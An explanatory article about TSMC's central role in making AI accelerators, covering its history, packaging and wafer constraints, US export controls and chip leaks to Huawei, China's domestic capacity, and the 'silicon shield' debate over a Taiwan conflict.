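# TSMC and AI: who makes the chips, who can control them, and what a Taiwan conflict would do

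## How TSMC came to make nearly all advanced AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a contract chipmaker based in Hsinchu, in north-western Taiwan. It manufactures chips that other companies design, including nearly all of the most advanced processors for training and running AI models. It makes most of these processors in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. These facts underlie three ideas about AI and security: that whoever controls TSMC's output can steer AI development, that its factories protect Taiwan from attack, and that building more of them abroad reduces the danger. All three depend on how strong TSMC's position is and how much that position relies on other companies.

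Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 at the invitation of Taiwan's government. The government provided nearly half of the starting capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips provided more than a quarter, along with production technology. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest.

At the time, most companies that designed chips also made them. A designer without a factory had to rent spare capacity from a manufacturer that might sell a competing product. The manufacturer could learn from the design or delay the order. TSMC was a foundry, a company that makes chips others have designed, and it was a "pure-play" foundry because it sold none of its own. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC attributes its customers' trust to a commitment it made in 1987 never to compete with them. Using a pure-play foundry let people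 start a chip company without paying for a factory, or "fab". Nvidia, which was founded in 1993, has never owned one. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

The state's share has shrunk since then. Simply Wall St's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Ownership* lists Taiwan's National Development Fund as the largest shareholder, with 6.38%. TSMC lists a representative of the fund among its ten directors. Foreign investors own most of the company. Chang retired in 2018, when Mark Liu became chairman and C.C. Wei became chief executive. Wei has held both posts since 2024.

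For its first decades TSMC trailed Intel in technology. Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm or 2nm. The names no longer correspond to any physical length, but each new node fits more transistors into the same area and does the same work with less power. Revenue from smartphone chips paid for TSMC's advances. Apple began moving its phone processors to TSMC in 2014, and its yearly orders gave TSMC a large customer for each new node as soon as it was ready. Problems with Intel's 10nm process then delayed it by several years, and the American foundry GlobalFoundries gave up on 7nm in 2018. When demand for AI chips took off in 2023, only Samsung and Intel were still trying to keep up with TSMC.

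### From a design to a finished accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its designers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, following rules that TSMC writes for each node. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel therefore means redoing much of the physical layout under different rules.

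TSMC turns the finished design into a set of masks, one for each patterned layer. In lithography, a machine projects a mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new material and polish it flat. This cycle repeats for dozens of layers over about three months. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon.

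A processor die on its own would spend much of its time waiting for data. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which the company says integrates several processor chips with stacks of HBM. The chips and memory sit side by side on a base called an interposer, which has far denser wiring than a circuit board. In one version, the base is a single slab of silicon. For larger products, TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a cheaper material. The package is tested again before it goes to the companies that build servers.

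Much AI hardware still uses the 5nm generation. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's Instinct MI300 series use 4nm variants that TSMC counts as 5nm, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Among newer designs, Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3nm, while AMD chose 2nm for the compute dies of its MI450 series. Google publishes little about the nodes of its TPUs, but outside analysts place them in the 5nm and 3nm families. OpenAI designed its first accelerator with the chip company Broadcom, and press reports in 2025 said it would use TSMC's 3nm process.

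### What TSMC cannot make itself

TSMC depends on one supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for its most important machines. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest layers of a leading-edge chip. No foundry has managed to produce 3nm or 2nm chips in volume without them. ASML also makes a newer version, High-NA EUV, which prints finer detail but covers only half the area per exposure and costs much more. Wei told analysts on TSMC's October 2026 call that the company planned to adopt High-NA in 2030, when the machines should be mature and cheap enough, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report and transcript of the call. When an analyst suggested that this left TSMC behind some competitors, Wei denied that adopting it later was a disadvantage.

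TSMC also relies on other companies for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. If the memory is late, TSMC can't ship accelerators, even if it has finished the processor dies. ASML and the memory makers could therefore stop AI chip production much as someone who controlled TSMC could.

### Why rivals have not caught up

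In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei told analysts that developing a new node, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Customers also have to commit early, because they run test chips and adapt their designs to the process long before the fab is full. Wei repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry is unlike buying milk at 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can try the next shop.

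Wei has an obvious interest in telling investors that nobody can catch up, but the record of the two companies with the best chance supports his claim fairly well. Both have plenty of money, decades of experience and access to ASML's machines.

Samsung is the closest to a full alternative, because it makes processors and HBM and also packages them. In 2020 it produced Nvidia's gaming GPUs, a major product. Samsung began 3nm production in 2022, slightly ahead of TSMC, but then struggled to get enough working chips from each wafer. In July 2025 it won a contract to make AI chips for Tesla, worth $16.5 billion spread over years. TSMC now takes in more revenue than that about every five weeks.

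Intel started volume production on its 18A node, which competes with TSMC's 2nm, in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. The US government had taken a stake of about 10% in the company that August. Intel may have a more immediate opening in packaging. Analysts on the July call said that its EMIB-T method, which also joins processors and memory, was gaining ground with customers. Wei welcomed this because TSMC was so short of packaging capacity that a second supplier would help it sell more wafers, which are most of its business. If Intel succeeded in packaging, the shortage would ease, but TSMC would still make the processor dies.

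Another analyst on the call said that several American companies were talking to Samsung and Intel about foundry work, which is unsurprising when supply is this tight. If Wei's timetable is right, talks in 2026 would lead to large volumes around the end of the decade.

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. It has roughly 70% of contract chipmaking under the usual definition. TSMC prefers a broader measure, "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging, testing and companies that make their own non-memory chips. On that measure, its share was 40% in 2025, up from 34% the year before. Its share of advanced AI accelerators is much higher than either figure.

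TSMC's lead also funds the research that maintains it. The company spent 6.5% of its 2025 revenue, or nearly $8 billion, on research and development. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.7 billion and its gross margin was 66.4%, as 张 reports. Chips from 7nm and more advanced nodes brought in 79% of wafer revenue: 8% from 2nm, 33% from 3nm, 28% from 5nm and 10% from 7nm. TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

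High-performance computing accounted for 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, up from 58% in 2025. The category includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, ordinary servers and base stations as well as AI accelerators, so 68% is an upper limit on the accelerators' share, though commentators sometimes treat it as the AI share. AI demand is probably the main reason for the rise.

### How many wafers a million chips need

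Some arithmetic shows what TSMC's capacity means for AI. The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The wafer's area divided by the die's gives πd²/4A. That count is too high, because the round edge cuts through some of the dies, and the subtraction corrects for it by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

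Nvidia's H100, the accelerator behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, has a die of 814 mm². A standard 300 mm wafer has the area of 86.8 such dies, but a common formula subtracts 23.4 for partial dies at the edge, leaving about 63. If 80% of those work and the rest have defects, each wafer yields about 50 good dies, so a million good dies need about 20,000 wafers.

The 80% yield is an assumption, since foundries keep their yields secret. At 60%, the number of wafers needed rises to about 26,500. Designers also allow for defects. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so a die with a flaw in one block can still be sold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPU joins two dies of about the H100's size, so a million of them would need around 40,000 wafers at 80% yield.

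TSMC's total capacity in 2025 was more than 17 million wafers (in 300 mm equivalents), so 20,000 wafers is about a tenth of one percent of it. Wafers can still be a constraint, because only a small part of that capacity can make 3nm chips. The rest includes old production lines that make chips for cars and household appliances. Accelerators compete for the 3nm capacity with phone processors, networking chips and the central processors (CPUs) that run alongside accelerators in data centres.

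Packaging is a tighter constraint, partly because so few of the largest packages fit on a round wafer. Engineers measure the base of a CoWoS package in multiples of the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm². TSMC now produces packages five times that size, according to 张, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. A 300 mm wafer has room for 63 H100 dies but only about a dozen square bases of the five-times size. At fourteen times, fewer than four would fit. To keep costs down, TSMC is therefore working on a method called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

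### Capacity as a limit on AI growth

Packaging was the first part of the chain to run short. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage of AI chips was really a shortage of CoWoS packaging, and expected it to ease in about a year and a half. TSMC set out to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but demand grew faster than capacity both times. On the July 2026 call, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

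Forecasters have included these limits in their estimates of how fast AI can advance. The best-known such forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. It considered electricity, chips, data and the delays inside very large computing clusters. For chips, it took packaging and HBM as the near-term constraints and projected the manufacturers' expansion plans forward. Its central estimate was that chip supply would allow a training run using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for about 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Electricity was the tighter limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

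At 50 good dies per wafer, 100 million H100s would take 2 million wafers. The real number would be lower because later chips do more work per wafer, but this gives a rough sense of how much TSMC would have to produce to meet the forecast. Epoch's range was from 20 million to 400 million chips. Much of that uncertainty comes from how much TSMC and the memory makers will decide to build, which is hard to predict from past trends.

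In his compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027. He expected chip production to grow 1.65 times a year and better chips to supply the rest, so in this forecast, too, most of the growth would come from fabs making more chips.

By 2026 the shortage had spread well beyond packaging. On TSMC's July call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "very big". Machines for testing finished chips were scarce, as were power-management chips, which regulate the electricity in AI servers and are made on decades-old nodes. Memory was scarce enough for one memory maker to reach a gross margin of 86%. In October TSMC's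 finance chief, Wendell Huang, said chipmaking equipment was also in tight supply.

TSMC has not raised its prices enough to close the gap between supply and demand. Wei said that customers could not survive the four- or fivefold price increases seen elsewhere, and that TSMC works with them to divide up the wafers. Because price does not ration the scarce wafers, TSMC's allocation helps decide which AI companies grow.

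### How much to build

TSMC could have built more capacity sooner, but its reluctance is commercially sound. If it builds too little, it loses some sales and AI companies lose growth. If it builds too much and demand drops, its customers can simply order less, while TSMC is left with idle fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, ran into this reluctance early. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that he had put to TSMC a plan for 36 new fabs, along with data centres, costing about $7 trillion. TSMC's executives reportedly found it so absurd that they began calling him a "podcasting bro". At its 2026 rate of investment, TSMC would take more than a century to spend $7 trillion.

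That rate has risen steeply. TSMC invested about $30 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. It budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, then raised that in July to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei gave demand as the main reason but also mentioned rising equipment prices, so some of the extra money will not produce more chips. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. Altman's plan still looks fantastical beside these sums, but his judgement that demand for AI chips would far exceed what TSMC was preparing for has held up better than the executives' reported scorn.

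TSMC is still wary of its customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that each customer's forecast is honest, but that when "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Several AI companies may each be planning to win the same business, and their forecasts cannot all come true, so TSMC marks down the total. It also sends its own staff to American data centres to check on construction and power supplies, so that its chips do not end up in a warehouse.

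By October Wei's tone had become more combative. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, 13 of them planned for Taiwan and the rest abroad, and Wei said the company did not want to leave business to others. It was in talks to use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites people in the supply chain who saw the call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power.

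New investment takes time to produce chips, even on an established node. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3nm, converting 5nm equipment and building new fabs. The latest, which Wei announced in October 2026 for the southern city of Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Until then, AI companies will have to share the output of fabs that TSMC committed to earlier, when it expected less demand.

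## Can AI be governed through TSMC? The argument and the export-control record

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it by comparing computing power with AI's other ingredients. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and their owners can keep others from using them. Very few companies can make them, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. Governments could therefore use chips to find out who is building large AI systems, influence who gets to build them, and enforce rules.

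Applied to TSMC, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Nearly all of those chips come from TSMC.
3. A government can tell TSMC whom to supply.
4. Anyone whom TSMC stops supplying will need years to replace it.

TSMC's dominance is the least disputed of these premises. The need for large numbers of chips is also well supported, though the number varies. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market. American companies were then building clusters many times that size. But TSMC made the silicon in all 2,048 chips, and serving a popular model to millions of users takes far more hardware than one training run. Sastry and colleagues concede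 that better algorithms make large numbers of chips less necessary over time. They also concede that some dangerous but narrow systems need little computing power, which means chip controls would do little to limit those systems.

The other two premises are about power and time, and the export controls of the past six years have tested both.

### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

In practice, it is the US government that directs TSMC. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, some of those controls cover goods that have never been in the United States.

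The rule is based on the American tools used to design and make chips. Chip designers use software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC's fabs use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and no leading-edge fab runs without them. BIS can therefore treat a chip made in Tainan as the "direct product" of American technology. TSMC needs an American licence to ship to the customers, or ship the kinds of chip, that BIS specifies, even if the chip goes straight from Taiwan to China and no American takes part in the sale. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk a fine and, far worse, the loss of the machines, spare parts and software that keep it running.

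Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, shows how much difference the rule makes. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars organisations from receiving controlled goods without a licence. That stopped many American suppliers but not TSMC. The listing generally covered foreign-made goods only if American content made up more than 25% of their value, and TSMC concluded that its chips fell below that. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and in August to almost any chip made with American technology and bound for Huawei. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and stopped shipping to the company in mid-September.

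Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC's revenue still grew by 31% in dollar terms in 2020, partly because other customers took up Huawei's capacity. Complying with US export controls cost TSMC little that year, but it might have cost more in a slump.

BIS then applied the rule more widely. In April 2021 it listed Phytium, a Chinese designer of supercomputer processors, and TSMC reportedly suspended Phytium's orders. In October 2022 BIS switched from restricting named customers to restricting chips by performance, so any chip above set thresholds needed a licence to go to China, whoever had designed it. BIS (2023) tightened those controls a year later, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (BIS 2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

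TSMC's own fab in Nanjing, China, is subject to the same authority. Until the end of 2025, it could import American tools under a standing permission. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* reports TSMC's announcement that the site would lose this permission. The fab now operates under an annual licence, which Washington can decline to renew.

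Taiwan has its own export controls, but it has tended to act after the United States. It added Huawei to its list of restricted customers in June 2025, six years after the United States did.

A government can direct TSMC, but its aims may change. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). TSMC makes the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Governing AI through TSMC therefore depends on the aims of successive American administrations as well as their legal reach.

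### The dies that reached Huawei

The 2020 cutoff stopped orders placed in Huawei's name. It did less about orders that other companies placed.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to learn how they were made, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerators. It told TSMC, which notified the American authorities. The die matched a 7nm die ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove it. The Commerce Department still put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, in a batch of 16 companies. According to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, the department accused them of helping China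 develop advanced chips for weapons.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The department does not appear to have imposed one since.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 compute governance paper and was by then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of the Sophgo design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so 3 million would be enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. The number must be lower, because Huawei had already used some dies in the single-die 910B and would have lost others in packaging. Even so, the leak was very large. Epoch AI, in a 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend units of all kinds in 2025, so 1.5 million is nearly two years' output at that rate.

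The order was tiny for TSMC. Epoch estimates that each logic die in the 910C is about 665 mm². About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, by the formula used earlier for the H100, and 64 of them work, assuming an 80% yield. Three million good dies would then take about 47,000 wafers, less than 0.3% of what TSMC can process in a year. The reported penalty fits this estimate. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million, or roughly $10,700 a wafer, a believable price for 7nm.

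An order that small is easy to miss in the accounts, but the die should have stood out. At 665 mm², it was about four-fifths the size of the H100's. Bitcoin-mining chips are tiny, and few products other than AI accelerators and big server processors need a die that large. TSMC had the layout, but it did not know who would end up with the finished dies, and the rules at the time let it rely heavily on what its customer said about them.

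### Changing what TSMC has to prove

The United States responded by making TSMC responsible for finding out. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop sending Chinese customers chips of 7nm or below that could be used for AI. A letter can take effect within days but binds only the company that receives it. In January 2025 BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule.

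This rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16nm, 14nm or below is an AI chip for data centres, and so needs a licence for China and other restricted destinations. In its original form, the rule gave a foundry three ways to rebut the presumption:

- The designer was one that BIS had approved, or had "authorised" for the time being.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
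- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the transistor count.

In the last two cases, BIS also allowed somewhat higher counts in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a typical phone processor has fewer than 30 billion, so the test separates the two without relying on the designer's description. The packaging step matters because without it a designer could order several modest dies and later join them into one powerful accelerator.

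Authorised status was open to designers based in Taiwan or in countries friendly to the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff, they could not have a parent company in China and had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. A list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that had set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Because that rule overlapped with the foundry rule, it became unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that the announcement had left open whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without any of the new checks. The Sophgo leak had happened when TSMC sent dies to a company with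 no declared link to Huawei.

Chinese designers could also still use the transistor-count tests until BIS largely closed that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. BIS says the changes "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in countries that face a licence requirement for AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remaining routes now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Korean report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), says the route through approved packaging companies was cut back deeply to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

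TSMC immediately halted affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Those customers can generally still have chips made at 28nm and 40nm, provided the chips use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's staff must also look into customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules.

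Another of Reuters' sources said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process until that week. Reuters could not verify how those chips came to be made. If the source is right, some Chinese designers were still getting AI chips made at TSMC two years after the Sophgo discovery, either lawfully under the transistor test or by evading it.

The new rule also affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. These make up much of what Chinese companies order at 16nm and 14nm, production technologies that are about ten years old. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among the products at risk. Some of that business will presumably go to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which also offers 14nm, and stricter controls on TSMC would send it more.

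### What China can make without TSMC

The main objection to using the chokepoint at all is that cutting Chinese companies off gives them a strong reason to build a replacement. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. Before 2020 Huawei could buy the world's best chips from TSMC and had little reason to put up with worse ones from SMIC. By August 2023 it was selling a phone with a 7nm processor that SMIC had made. The effort has spread to packaging, where specialist firms and start-ups are joining the country's largest companies, according to *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026).

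China is still far from producing a replacement in volume. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, against 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

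Some of that output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of these parts by the end of 2026 and then depend much more on Chinese suppliers.

Two shortages hold those suppliers back. The first is of EUV machines, which ASML may not sell to China. SMIC instead prints fine layers by exposing the wafer several times with older equipment, which is slow and produces more defects. Its best process in mass production packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5nm before the end of the decade. Huawei has responded by using smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect, and wiring hundreds of chips together into one system.

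High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. Epoch expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, but expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte by then. Together, these would leave Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output if it used only Chinese memory. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach about 11%.

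These forecasts depend on Huawei's published plans and on how fast Chinese memory makers expand, but they would have to be very wrong for China to catch up before 2030. That supports those who defend the controls as a way to buy time. They can also point out that the Chinese state was spending heavily on chips well before 2020, so some of the push for self-sufficiency would have come anyway. The objection is right that Chinese production is rising, since Huawei's is nearly doubling in a year, but it is weaker as a claim about how much China can produce.

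The value of this delay depends on how AI develops. If the next few years are decisive, a large American lead in computing until 2030 could matter enormously, and a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 would be a small drawback by comparison. If AI's effects come more gradually, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply and sped up the rise of a lasting competitor for a temporary advantage. The controls may also change how China weighs an attack on Taiwan.

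### What a foundry cannot see

TSMC knows which dies it made and who ordered them, but it cannot tell who is using the finished accelerators, or for what, once they are in a server. Sastry and colleagues want to do much more than deny chips to particular buyers. Their ideas include an international register of AI chips and requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run. A foundry could help with the register by recording each chip as it leaves the factory. The rest would have to happen at data centres and cover the American companies that buy most of TSMC's accelerators. The export-control record shows that the chokepoint can deny chips to a rival, but its use for safety is untested because Washington has never used TSMC to slow or steer those companies.

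For years, a Chinese company barred from buying an accelerator could lawfully rent time on the same model in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A foundry does not see such rentals, so checks on later customers like Sophgo would not have prevented them.

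The November 2026 rule also narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, a little over a third of the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

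BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's work between its own linked sites. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, although training one large model across them would be slow and awkward. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

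## Does TSMC protect Taiwan, and what would a conflict cost?

The belief that Taiwan's electronics industry protects the island is older than TSMC's lead over Intel. It is still known by the name Craig Addison (2000) gave it in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, which he expanded into a book the next year. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison argued that the world economy depended so heavily on chips that an attack on Taiwan would badly hurt the attacker. Andy Grove of Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2009).

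People now use "silicon shield" for two claims: that China will not attack because it would lose Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would fight to keep them. Export controls weaken the first claim and strengthen the second, because more of TSMC's best output goes to American companies and less to Chinese ones.

### What might hold China back

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that the controls have gone far enough to be dangerous. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might see stopping TSMC's output as a way to hurt their rival more than themselves. The paper adds that this advantage shrinks as TSMC builds fabs in America, which could tempt Beijing to act early.

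This argument is about AI chips, but China buys much else from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones, which go into cars, machinery and household electronics. It estimates that a year-long blockade would cost China 8.9% of its GDP, mostly through the loss of chips, and that this would be nearly three times the American loss. The controls have reduced what China would lose in AI, but most of the other costs remain.

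It is harder to say whether such costs would deter Beijing. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to outweigh AI in any decision about Taiwan. The prospect of losing a tenth of the economy gives a leader who can wait good reason to do so, but one who thinks Taiwan is about to separate permanently may accept the loss. Bloomberg Economics considers this belief the most likely trigger for a full assault. The shield would therefore probably deter Beijing least in that situation, when Taiwan would need it most.

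Chinese commentators have occasionally treated TSMC as a prize. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed research centre in Beijing, said China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Chen also complained that TSMC was moving factories to the United States. No senior Chinese official seems to have said anything similar in public. The government's Taiwan Affairs Office has mostly accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving the company away to the Americans.

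The peace so far does not prove that the shield works. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) event *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, warned that officials often credit their own strategy when an attack does not happen, without studying why it didn't. American intelligence agencies, quoted in Thornhill (2026), believe that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. A working shield could explain this, but so could doubts about China's army or a preference for pressure over war.

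### What the United States would be fighting for

No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, and Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would. The United States has reasons besides chips to care about the island. It sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during the crisis of 1996, when TSMC was a minor company. Taiwan is also part of the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines that limits the Chinese navy's reach, and American allies would take a failure to help Taiwan as a sign that the United States might not defend them either.

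Chips add to these motives, but dependence on TSMC gives Washington a much better reason to prevent a war than to join one. By the time an American president had to decide whether to intervene, the fighting or blockade would probably have stopped the fabs already. Intervention might restore production later or keep the fabs out of Chinese control, but it could not prevent the interruption in chip supply, and a longer war would make damage to the fabs more likely.

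Dependence can also cause resentment. During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump said that Taiwan should pay for its defence and accused it of taking America's chip business. Many people in Taiwan worry that America will have even less reason to defend them once TSMC makes more chips in Arizona.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

The silicon shield relies on damage that a war would cause anyway, but *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed threatening to cause it deliberately. If the United States can't stop China from taking Taiwan, they argued, it should help ensure that conquest would leave China worse off. Taiwan would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism so that Beijing couldn't hope Taiwan would change its mind. China made only a small share of the chips it used, so the loss would last for years after the fighting ended.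 McKinney and Harris also liked that the plan would not depend on America's willingness to fight.

The plan depends on Taiwan being willing to destroy its most valuable company, and Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that destroying TSMC was unnecessary because the company could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment. In May 2023 US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned blowing up the fabs as one idea under discussion. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

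The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to destroying the fabs because Taiwan would need its own chips to make missiles during a war, and argues that a chip embargo would threaten China more effectively. The point about missiles seems minor, since many weapons use older chips and a country can stockpile them. An embargo is the better alternative because the United States and its allies could impose one without Taiwan's help and lift it as part of a settlement, while destroying a fab can't be undone. If Chen was right that captured fabs would stop working anyway, explosives would add little to the threat and would frighten the people they were meant to protect.

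### Invasion

TSMC's main sites in Taiwan, at Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, are all on the west coast facing China, and each has a military air base nearby. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims precisely at military targets. But production would probably stop before a missile hit a fab. Staff would leave or stay at home, and cyberattacks or military strikes on the grid could cut the power. The machines need uninterrupted power, and a sudden cut can ruin wafers that have been in production for weeks.

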